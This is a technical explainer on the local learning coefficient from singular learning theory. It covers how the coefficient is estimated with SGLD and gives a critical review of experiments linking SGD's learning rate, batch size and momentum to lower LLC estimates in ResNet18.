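# How SGD's learning rate, batch size and momentum affect the local learning coefficient

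## What the local learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's weights can vary before its loss rises. In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) trained ResNet18 image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates. They interpreted this as implicit regularization, a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss.

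The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, whose parameters no amount of data can uniquely determine.

### SGD and its three settings

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable weights. The loss measures how badly the network fits the data. For a classifier, it is usually the negative log probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that decreases the loss most steeply. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples, which reduces computation but adds random error to each step.

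Each training step changes the weights w to w − ηg, where η is the training learning rate and g is the gradient averaged over a batch of B examples. The variance of the error in g falls roughly as 1/B, so smaller batches make training noisier. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients too. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) compares the weights to a body moving through a viscous fluid, with a forgetting factor m that controls how far back this dependence reaches. In the usual form of the update, a constant gradient builds up to 1/(1 − m) times its size, so m = 0.9 eventually makes the steps ten times as long.

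### Singular models

A classifier that outputs probabilities is a statistical model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls such a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights move slightly in each direction. Where the matrix is not invertible, the weights can move in some direction without changing the predictions to first order.

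Neural networks fail both conditions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the simple example of a weight matrix with one column of zeros. The unit that feeds that column has no effect on anything downstream, so its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. A solution with a lot of this freedom is degenerate, and the LLC measures how much of it there is.

### The LLC as a volume exponent

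Take a solution w₀, a set of weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and allow the loss to exceed that minimum by a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights that stay within the tolerance. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and the LLC is the exponent λ that governs the shrinking:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the loss tolerance falls, so many weights near w₀ are nearly as good as w₀. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ in bits. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

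Two losses, each with two weights, show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the weights within tolerance form a cross around them. Inside the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers less than 0.01 percent of the square, while the cross covers 19 percent.

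For a product of even powers like this one there is a simple rule. Each factor w^(2k) offers the exponent 1/(2k), and the smallest offer wins, so the factor with the larger power sets λ. Ties bring in a logarithm. In Levine's example, a²b², both factors offer 1/2, and the area within tolerance is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The general law is therefore

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(q − 1)

where c is a constant and the whole number q is the multiplicity, equal to 2 for a²b² and to 1 for the other two losses. A logarithm grows more slowly than any power, so λ does most of the work.

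In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. Near the minimum, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the weights can move a distance proportional to √ε along each of d axes, so the volume they can occupy is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2). ResNet18 has roughly eleven million weights. If it were regular, all its solutions would have the same LLC, about five and a half million, so the LLC could not distinguish between them.

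λ equals half the number of non-flat directions when the set of minima is a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. This rule does not hold in general, as Lau and colleagues show with the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. The line has a flat direction and λ = 1/2. The origin is an isolated minimum with no flat direction, yet it is more degenerate, with λ = 1/4, because the loss near it rises only as the eighth power of the distance.

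### How the LLC differs from curvature

Researchers have more often measured the flatness of a solution by its curvature, meaning the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Curvature differs from λ, which can stay the same when the curvature changes. Changing the first example from w₁² + w₂² to 100w₁² + w₂² raises the curvature along w₁ a hundredfold and turns the disc into an ellipse of area πε/10. The area still halves whenever ε halves, so λ is still 1. The higher curvature changes only the constant c in the volume law, not the exponent.

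Curvature does not distinguish between degenerate directions. A loss that rises as w⁴ and one that rises as w⁸ both have zero curvature at the minimum, but their local learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/8. Flatness measures based on the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant are undefined at such minima because the determinant is zero.

Unlike curvature, the LLC also keeps its value under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, provided the loss is rewritten in the new coordinates. Such a change stretches volumes near the solution by a factor that lies between two positive constants, so the new V(ε) lies between two constant multiples of the old one, and both shrink with the same exponent. This matters for networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Dividing the weights and biases that go into a layer of such units by a positive number α and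 multiplying the outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling can change the curvature by an arbitrarily large amount, but it does not change the true LLC. The invariance holds only in the limit of small ε, because the volume V(ε) at a fixed tolerance can change.

The LLC measures how much information it takes to pick out a solution within a particular model, and doesn't directly measure how simple the function itself is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is simpler by this measure. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this kind of mismatch is less extreme in real networks.

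### Why a Bayesian learner prefers a low LLC

The case for treating λ as a measure of complexity comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior distribution over all of them and, after seeing n examples, multiplies the prior by exp(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss on those examples. The result, once normalized, is the posterior. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total unnormalized weight, so regions with low free energy hold most of the posterior. For a small neighbourhood of a solution w₀, Watanabe's theory gives

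free energy ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n

with smaller corrections, one of which involves the multiplicity.

Weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum have similar posterior density, because nL changes by less than one across them. Their volume, V(1/n), is proportional to n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm gives the second term, λ log n. A solution therefore gains posterior weight by fitting the data better or by having more neighbours that fit almost as well. For regular models, the second term becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, warn that applying the regular formula to a singular model can lead to choosing the wrong model.

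Wang and Murfet express the tradeoff between two solutions as the log of their posterior odds, which equals n times the difference in loss plus log n times the difference in LLC, where n is the number of training examples. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images with 50,000 training examples. For that n, log n is about 10.8, so an LLC lower by 100 makes up for a loss that is higher by about 0.022 per example. If the two losses are equal, the solution with the lower LLC is favoured. The loss term grows faster with n than the LLC term, so a degenerate solution with a slightly worse fit can be more probable on a small dataset but less probable on a larger one.

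All of this is a theorem about Bayesian learning, whereas SGD follows one path through the weights and stops somewhere. Wang and Murfet write that the correspondence between what SGD finds and what the posterior favours "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and Levine lists connecting the two as an open problem. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a partial result for noise of equal strength in all directions and a learning rate going to zero. In that setting, the candidate limiting motion runs toward the more singular minima, but Larsson does not prove convergence to that limit, and the method does not cover SGD's uneven noise. The Bayesian theorem also has conditions that may not hold here. It assumes a model that is analytic in its weights, which ReLU networks generally are not, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it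 is unclear whether a further condition, on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio, holds for real data.

### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly in eleven million dimensions, but λ can be estimated by sampling weights near w₀ with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). Here β is an inverse temperature. A small β flattens the distribution and lets the samples reach higher losses. Let t be the amount by which a sample's loss exceeds the loss at w₀. By the volume law, ignoring the logarithm, the volume of weights with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ − 1), so t has a density proportional to t^(λ − 1) exp(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

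The estimator can be checked on a regular model, where d quadratic directions should give a local learning coefficient of d/2. Each direction contributes exactly 1/2 to the estimate, whatever its curvature, because samples move less along steep directions and farther along shallow ones, so both add the same amount to the average loss. The total is therefore d/2, as expected.

In practice, we have only the loss on a finite training set, which differs from the population loss by a random amount. Watanabe's main theorem shows that, for this training loss and β = 1/log n (usually written β*), the average of nL over the samples equals its value at the best parameter plus λ log n, plus a random fluctuation of order √(λ log n). The λ log n term outgrows the fluctuation as n increases. At β = 1, the term containing λ would have constant size and would not stand out from the other constant terms.

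Watanabe's theorem covers the whole weight space, and the LLC belongs to one solution. Lau and colleagues therefore tie the samples to w₀ with a Gaussian factor and draw the weights with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ* L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² )

where the localization strength γ sets how hard the samples are pulled back. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for suitable γ the Gaussian version has the same coefficient as the true LLC. The LLC estimate is then

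nβ* × [mean sampled loss − loss at w₀]

For CIFAR-10, nβ* is 50,000 divided by 10.82, or about 4,621. If the loss of the sampled weights averages 0.1 above that of the trained network, the LLC estimate is about 462. Two networks whose estimates differ by 100 differ by only about 0.022 in this average increase, so small errors in the sampled loss change the estimate considerably. The 0.022 matches the figure in the posterior trade above because 1/(nβ*) is log n/n.

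What remains is to draw the samples. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which looks much like SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step. The sampler starts at w₀ and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) × [ −nβ* × g + γ(w₀ − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

where g is again the gradient of the loss on a random batch. The letter ε, which stood for the loss tolerance earlier, here stands for the sampling step size. This setting belongs to the measurement and is separate from the training learning rate η, which did its work before the measurement began. The gradient term pulls the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward w₀, and the noise keeps them moving. After enough steps the loss stops climbing and levels off. One throws away the samples from before that point and averages the loss over the rest.

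The process would settle into the distribution above if the gradients were exact and the steps very small. With batch gradients and finite steps, it reaches that distribution only approximately, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees the sampler's convergence. The LLC estimate can therefore differ from the true LLC.

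## The experiments that varied SGD's settings

Lau, Murfet and Wei introduced the estimator in August 2023, before the ResNet18 results. Their preprint, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, contains no ResNet18 experiments. They tried the estimator on models with two weights, whose coefficients they could calculate exactly, and on a network of about 1.9 million weights that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained this network 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, a variant designed to find wide regions of low loss. Both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 512 images, so the experiment could not show the effect of changing these settings.

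*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, February 2024) checked the estimator against known values in networks without nonlinearities, again without varying SGD's settings. The ResNet18 experiments appeared later that year, when Zach Furman and George Wang joined the three original authors to revise and retitle the 2023 preprint. The AISTATS conference published the revised paper as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, May 2025). The revision replaced the original under the same preprint entry, so readers can easily credit the ResNet18 experiments to the 2023 version by mistake.

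### Three sweeps on ResNet18

Lau and colleagues ran three sweeps, each a set of training runs that differed in only one setting. They based the design on 2022 experiments by Dherin and colleagues, who had proposed a different measure called geometric complexity. All the runs trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Steps per run | LLC estimate | Test accuracy |
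|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | falls as the learning rate rises | rises with the learning rate |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | falls as batches get smaller | rises as batches get smaller |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | falls as momentum rises | rises with momentum |

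Training loss reached zero in most of the runs, but the LLC estimates still differed between them. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps, or every 2,500 in the batch size sweep, and plotted the estimates over the course of training.

Each setting had five runs, each with a different random seed. The seed changed the initial weights, the path of training and the samples behind the LLC estimate, but not the split between training and test images. The plots show 95 percent confidence intervals, which the Seaborn plotting library computes by resampling the five runs. These intervals tend to be too narrow with so few runs, so a small gap between neighbouring curves is weak evidence of a real difference. The ordering across a whole sweep is better evidence, because five, seven or ten settings would rarely fall in the expected order by chance.

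### Repeats with momentum and an explicit penalty

Lau and colleagues repeated the learning rate and batch size sweeps with momentum fixed at 0.9 and everything else the same, and reported very similar conclusions. This is useful because the effect could have been limited to plain SGD, and people who train image classifiers with SGD usually use momentum.

They also tested explicit regularization by adding a penalty for large weights, α‖w‖², to the training loss, with α set to 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1. One set of runs used momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.0005 and 15,000 steps. The other used no momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 and 50,000 steps. In both sets, LLC estimates were lower with a stronger penalty.

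The penalty result is harder to interpret than the three sweeps. Lau and colleagues trained with the penalty but left it out of the loss when they estimated the LLC. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the gradients of the penalty and the original loss cancel, so the original loss has gradient −2αw there and is not at a minimum. The sampler can then move to points with lower loss than its starting point. This lowers the estimate, and can even make it negative, even if the solution is no more degenerate. The gradient also depends on α, so this mismatch could explain some of the fall in the estimates.

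The penalties were also unusually strong. Researchers commonly train ResNets with penalties between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the weakest nonzero penalty here was at least 20 times as large. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about weight decay at normal strengths.

With five seeds per setting, the three sweeps, two repeats and two penalty experiments would total 230 runs. Lau and colleagues list 208 ResNet18 experiments in their account of computing resources, and they removed some cases in which sampling had failed, so some settings may have fewer than five runs.

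### Separating noise from the length of training

A higher learning rate makes SGD noisier, but it also carries the network further along in training in the same number of steps. With small steps and no noise, gradient descent follows a fixed curve downhill from the initial weights, and its position on that curve depends on the sum of the step sizes, called the integrated learning rate. Momentum m effectively lengthens the steps, so for T steps at learning rate η the sum is ηT/(1 − m).

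Training length can also be measured in epochs, or passes through the training set. A run of T steps with batch size B makes TB/N passes, where N is the number of training images, here 50,000. The settings give the following values.

| Experiment | Epochs | Integrated learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate sweep | 307 | 150 to 6,000 |
| Learning rate sweep, momentum 0.9 | 307 | 1,500 to 60,000 |
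| Batch size sweep | 32 to 2,048 | 1,000 |
| Batch size sweep, momentum 0.9 | 32 to 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Momentum sweep | 205 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Explicit penalty, momentum 0.9 | 154 | 75 |
| Explicit penalty, no momentum | 512 | 50 |

The integrated learning rate was 40 times larger for the runs with a learning rate of 0.2 than for those at 0.005. The runs at 0.2 might therefore have lower LLC estimates because they had in effect trained for longer, rather than because of noise. The momentum sweep has the same problem over a tenfold range.

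This alternative is plausible because a network can keep changing after its training loss is almost zero. Cross-entropy, the loss in these experiments, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct, and can also become less sensitive to small changes in the weights. A more dramatic change occurs in grokking, when a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only after much more training. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that LLC estimates tracked the onset of generalization in small networks that learned addition modulo a prime number. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing solution with a lower one. If something similar happens in ResNet18, a run that is further along could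 have a lower LLC at the same training loss.

The batch size sweep avoids this problem. Every run took 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so the integrated learning rate was always 1,000. Without noise, runs that began from the same weights would have followed nearly the same path, whatever their batch size. But the variance of the gradient error was about 64 times larger with batches of 16 than with batches of 1,024. Smaller batches gave lower LLC estimates, which is the best evidence in these experiments that noise itself affects the LLC. The pattern held when momentum raised the integrated learning rate to 10,000.

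One complication is that ResNet18 normally contains batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over the current batch. Smaller batches make those averages less accurate, so batch size also affects what the network computes during training. Some of the effect on the LLC could come from batch normalization rather than from noise in the gradient direction.

The runs also made very different numbers of passes through the data. The network saw each image 32 times with batches of 16 and 2,048 times with batches of 1,024. The small-batch runs may therefore have had less opportunity to memorize unusual or mislabelled images, which could have given them a lower LLC. Most training losses reached zero, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because losses that look like zero on a plot can still differ between runs.

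No choice of settings could have removed this ambiguity completely. A common measure of the strength of SGD's noise is ηN/(B(1 − m)), and multiplying it by the number of epochs gives the integrated learning rate. Changing the noise strength therefore requires changing the number of epochs or the integrated learning rate too.

The sweeps are more convincing together than separately because they control for different things. Noisier training went with lower LLC estimates in every sweep. The learning rate and momentum sweeps hold the number of epochs fixed, so a difference in epochs cannot explain their results. The batch size sweep holds the integrated learning rate fixed, so a difference in that cannot explain its results. Someone who doubts the role of noise therefore needs at least two explanations.

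The estimates from earlier in training would allow a closer check. A run at a learning rate of 0.01 reaches an integrated learning rate of 300 after 30,000 steps, and a run at 0.1 reaches it after 3,000. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at both points. If the run at 0.1 already had the lower estimate, longer training could not be the reason. The same check is possible for batch size, because they also estimated the LLC when runs with batches of 16, 32, 64 and 128 had completed 32 epochs, after 100,000, 50,000, 25,000 and 12,500 steps respectively.

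Lau and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so they did not examine how the settings interact. A learning rate of 0.01 with momentum of 0.9 gives the same effective step size as a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum, and their experiments include both, at the same batch size and number of steps. Similar LLC estimates for this pair would suggest that momentum affects the LLC only by lengthening the steps. All of the evidence comes from one architecture and one dataset, and a different network might respond differently.

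### Lower LLC and higher test accuracy

In all three sweeps, the settings with lower LLC estimates also had higher test accuracy. The sweeps don't establish that simpler solutions caused the higher accuracy, because the training settings changed both quantities. Noise could improve accuracy in some other way and lower the LLC as a side effect.

Singular learning theory does connect the LLC to performance on new data, but the connection is weaker than the plots might suggest. Lau, Murfet and Wei gave a formula in the 2023 preprint for a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the weights near a solution w₀. Its expected test loss is approximately

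L(w₀) + λ/n

where L(w₀) is here the loss on the whole population of images, not only on the training set. They wrote that this "dispels the notion that the local learning coefficient itself determines test error". Two solutions can both have a training loss of zero and still have very different values of L(w₀), which λ does not measure.

The second term is also small at this scale. With 50,000 training images, lowering the LLC by 100 reduces the expected test loss by 0.002, and lowering it by 1,000 reduces the loss by 0.02. The formula applies to a Bayesian average over many networks in the limit of large n, so it may not describe a single network trained by SGD. But if it is roughly right, large differences in accuracy between the runs would have to come mainly from L(w₀).

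### Later experiments

No later paper appears to have repeated the ResNet18 sweeps. The closest extension is *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), which varied the learning rate, batch size, momentum and optimizer for fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Its results agree only partly with those of Lau and colleagues.

For SGD, they found relatively little correlation between the learning rate and the LLC estimate. The learning rate correlated more strongly with what they call the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly the volume of weights that SGD can reach grows over time. Batch size did correlate with the LLC estimate, but they attribute this to the estimator's sensitivity to batch size, not to a difference between the solutions. They also report that momentum correlated with the spectral dimension.

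The batch size explanation probably doesn't apply in the same form to the ResNet18 results, because Lau and colleagues used batches of 2,048 for every LLC estimate, whatever the training batch size. If it did apply, it would be a serious problem for those results. The lack of a learning rate effect in Hennick and De Baerdemacker's experiments is harder to dismiss. They used much smaller networks and an easier dataset, and sampled differently, with 400 draws, no discarded samples and a localization strength of 100 where Lau and colleagues used 1. Any of these differences could hide an effect, so their result does not refute the ResNet18 finding. But it is a reason not to assume that a higher learning rate lowers the LLC estimate in every network.

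They also compared SGD with Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

| Optimizer | Mean final LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.10 | 5.75 | 90.43% |
| SGD | 12.53 | 11.84 | 94.06% |

Adam had the lower LLC estimates and also the lower accuracy, the reverse of the relationship in the ResNet18 sweeps. These are averages over many settings, some of which may have suited one optimizer badly. For Adam, the standard deviation is almost twice the mean, so a few unusual runs could strongly influence the average. Still, the comparison shows that a lower LLC estimate is not a reliable sign of better accuracy when the optimizer changes.

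Differences in initial weights probably don't explain such a wide spread. When Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 identical networks with SGD from different starting points, the LLC estimates all fell between about 18 and 24.

There is less evidence from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker took three small language models already fully trained on simple stories and trained each for another 1,000 steps. The choice of optimizer made almost no difference to the LLC estimate, which was 32 with SGD and 32.05 with Adam for the smallest model, with one million weights, and 76.1 with SGD and 77.02 with Adam for a model with 15 million weights. But the learning rate was only 0.00001 and the models were already trained, so neither optimizer had much chance to reach a different solution. Testing whether SGD's settings affect the LLC of a transformer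 as they do in ResNet18 would require varying them from the start of training.

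## Whether the LLC estimates can support the comparison

Lau and colleagues compared LLC estimates, but their conclusion is about the true LLC. The estimates support that conclusion if their sampling errors are similar in every run, or small next to the differences between runs. They don't support it if the training settings change the error, because the error alone could then produce the whole pattern.

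### Checks against known answers

Exact learning coefficients are available for very few networks. The largest are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearities. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its solutions are highly degenerate. For example, multiplying one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by the inverse leaves the output unchanged.

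Furman and Lau used this formula because the tests in the 2023 preprint had left it unclear whether the estimator was accurate for large networks. Lau and colleagues report a version of the test on 545 randomly built networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The estimates were close to the formula's values over the whole range. They stayed close when SGD had to find the solution first, as it does in any real application.

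Furman and Lau also checked whether small batches distort the sampling. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some steps to correct for their finite size. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that batch noise does little harm in a small network, but weaker evidence that the estimates were right, because both samplers used the same step size and would have underestimated the LLC by similar amounts if the chains had been too short.

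*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reports a harder test, which compared five samplers against exact LLCs at both the most degenerate solutions and more typical ones. The earlier test had only a lower bound for its randomly chosen solutions, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among a network's perfect solutions. Estimates from plain SGLD, which Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18, were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps did not fix this and made more chains fail numerically.

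Two adaptive samplers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, were accurate and ranked networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, although they overestimated the LLC at typical solutions. If plain SGLD has the same bias in ResNet18, it would exaggerate a real difference between a more and a less degenerate solution but would not create a false one.

Deep linear networks are also an easier case than ResNet18 in one respect. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a deep linear network is always half the number of non-flat directions, whereas in general this is only an upper bound. The tests therefore don't cover more degenerate losses such as w⁸.

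Nobody knows the true LLC of a trained ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues acknowledge that LLC estimates for it "cannot be calibrated". They argue that relative values are still useful when the models share a context and only one factor varies. The benchmark partly supports this, because the adaptive samplers ranked networks correctly even at step sizes too small for accurate values. But those networks differed in depth and width, so their LLCs were probably much further apart than those of ResNet18 networks that differ only in their SGD settings.

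### How Lau and colleagues sampled ResNet18

For each sweep, Lau and colleagues used one calibration run to choose the sampling settings, then kept those settings for every checkpoint of every network in the sweep. All three sweeps used a sampling step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a localization strength of 1 and batches of 2,048 images. The chains ran for 3,000 steps in the learning rate and momentum sweeps and 2,500 in the batch size sweep. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of each chain and averaged the loss over the remaining 300 or 250 steps.

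Sampler settings chosen on one network did not suit all the others. Some chains diverged and some gave negative estimates, and Lau and colleagues removed these by hand. They say these cases were too rare to change the LLC curves and only widened the error bars. The removals probably did not create the trend. Divergence is more likely where the loss is steep, and negative estimates are more likely where training stopped above a minimum. If less noisy training leads to steeper solutions and noisier training stops further above a minimum, the removals took out high estimates from the less noisy runs and low estimates from the noisier ones, which would narrow the LLC gap between the two groups.

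The error in an LLC estimate can differ between networks even when the estimator's settings are the same, because it also depends on how steeply the loss curves around each checkpoint and on whether the checkpoint is at a minimum.

### What a short chain measures

The sampler starts at the solution and needs time to spread out. Take a direction in which the loss rises as (h/2)x², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the solution. Ignoring localization and batch noise, this direction contributes the following amount to the LLC estimate after t steps:

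½ × [1 − exp(−ε · nβ* · h · t)]

The contribution starts at zero and rises toward ½, the correct value for any positive curvature. The rate of increase depends on h. For the longer ResNet18 chains, nβ* is about 4,621 and the average retained step is about 2,850, so the product ε · nβ* · t is about 2.6. The table compares these chains with the penalty experiments, which used chains of 2,000 steps and a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and with the smallest deep linear networks, for which the product is about 41.

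| Curvature h | Learning rate and momentum sweeps | Penalty experiments | Smallest deep linear networks | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

In the ResNet18 sweeps, a direction contributes almost its full amount to the LLC estimate if its curvature is 1 or more, but hardly anything if its curvature is 0.01. A shallow direction contributes about 1.3 times its curvature, so two solutions with the same true LLC can have different estimates because one is shallower than the other. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 would need about 325,000 steps to reach 95 percent of its correct contribution.

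The deep linear tests do not reveal this problem because their chains moved farther. In the larger networks the product was even higher, between 69 and 344. The training inputs also ranged from −10 to 10, which made the loss steeper than it would have been with inputs of ordinary size.

The two simplifications in the formula make little difference. With γ = 1, localization would take about ten million steps to have an effect. The variance from batch noise is about 0.0005σ² times that of the sampler's Gaussian noise, where σ² is the variance of a single image's gradient for one weight. Batch noise would therefore matter only if σ² were very large.

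The weakness of localization also matters for the conjecture that the Gaussian pull leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of γ. Extending Watanabe's proofs gives only the coefficient with the pull included. If a ResNet18 chain ran until a pull of γ = 1 took effect, each of the eleven million weights that are free to move would spread by about 1. The sampler would then be about 3,300 units from the checkpoint, too far to be local. After 2,850 steps, the noise has moved each free weight by only about 0.024, for a total distance of about 80.

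The short chain therefore keeps the sampling local in ResNet18, and a proof of the conjecture would not establish what such a chain measures. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that a central issue in explaining why these samplers work is what determines the region a chain explores.

Loss traces from the ResNet18 chains could show how serious the problem is. Lau and colleagues recommend sampling until the loss is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean that the LLC is significantly underestimated. In the longer chains, the contribution from a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would still rise by about 10 percent over the last 300 steps. The example traces they published come from deep linear networks.

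### How training could change curvature alone

Short chains can explain the sweeps only if noisier training reduces curvature in the shallow directions. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 at 0.2. A direction with either curvature contributes almost exactly ½ to the LLC estimate, so this limit on sharpness does not act on the shallow directions. Two other mechanisms could reduce curvature in many directions at once.

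Growth in the weights can lower the LLC estimate. Batch normalization cancels any change in the overall scale of its inputs, so multiplying the weights that feed into it by c leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by c². Doubling the weights could lower a curvature from 0.4 to 0.1, and that curvature's contribution to the estimate from 0.33 to 0.12. The true LLC would stay the same, because this rescaling is a smooth change of coordinates.

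SGD without a penalty makes such weights grow. Because rescaling them does not affect the loss, the gradient g is perpendicular to the weight vector w. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step of plain SGD increases ‖w‖² by η²‖g‖². For the same gradient, a step at a learning rate of 0.2 adds 1,600 times as much as a step at 0.005. Smaller batches also speed up the growth because noise makes ‖g‖² larger, and momentum should speed it up by lengthening the steps.

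All three settings could therefore lower the LLC estimate without changing the true LLC. This problem could also affect the batch size sweep, which best separates noise from the length of training. The size of the effect is unclear. Gradients shrink as the weights grow and as the network fits its data, so the final weights would differ by much less than the factor of 1,600 suggests. Lau and colleagues plotted the LLC estimate, test accuracy and training loss, but not the size of the weights. One could test for the effect directly by rescaling the weights before each batch normalization layer to a common size, which does not change the network's function, and then estimating the LLC again.

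The penalty experiments are evidence against this explanation. A penalty shrinks the weights, which should raise the curvature and the estimate, but the estimates fell. However, the experiments do not rule out the explanation, because they have a separate problem with slopes.

Lau and colleagues tested whether the estimate changes when ReLU layers are rescaled by a factor α. In a small network, it stayed the same as they varied α over eight orders of magnitude. But they had to give the sampler a preconditioner (a separate step size for each group of weights), which they set by hand using the known value of α. This largely undoes the rescaling before sampling begins. They note that a practical sampler would have to learn its preconditioner. The sampler they describe for ResNet18 has no preconditioner.

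The other mechanism is the network's growing confidence. If a two-class classifier gives the correct label probability p, its cross-entropy loss is −log p, and the curvature of that loss with respect to the output score is p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 both are about 0.01, and at p = 0.999 both are about 0.001. Once a network fits its training data, the curvature with respect to the weights therefore falls roughly in proportion to the loss, as long as the scores remain equally sensitive to the weights.

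Two runs with training losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 would look identical on most plots, but one could have ten times the curvature of the other. This difference could lower the LLC estimates for runs with high learning rates or high momentum, because those runs are further along in training. It is less likely to affect the batch size sweep.

LLC estimates can drift late in training while a network's behaviour stays almost the same. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to navigate a small grid to a goal. In the last phase of training, the estimate fell gradually in every run, but the networks' choices and their shortfall from the best possible reward barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in how the weights represent the same policy. The true LLC may have fallen,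 but lower curvature could also produce a similar drift if the sampling chains were too short.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

As in the penalty experiments, a checkpoint on a slope lowers the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives the effect for a loss that is a straight slope with gradient g. Once the sampler has settled, the estimate is

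−(nβ*)² ‖g‖² / γ

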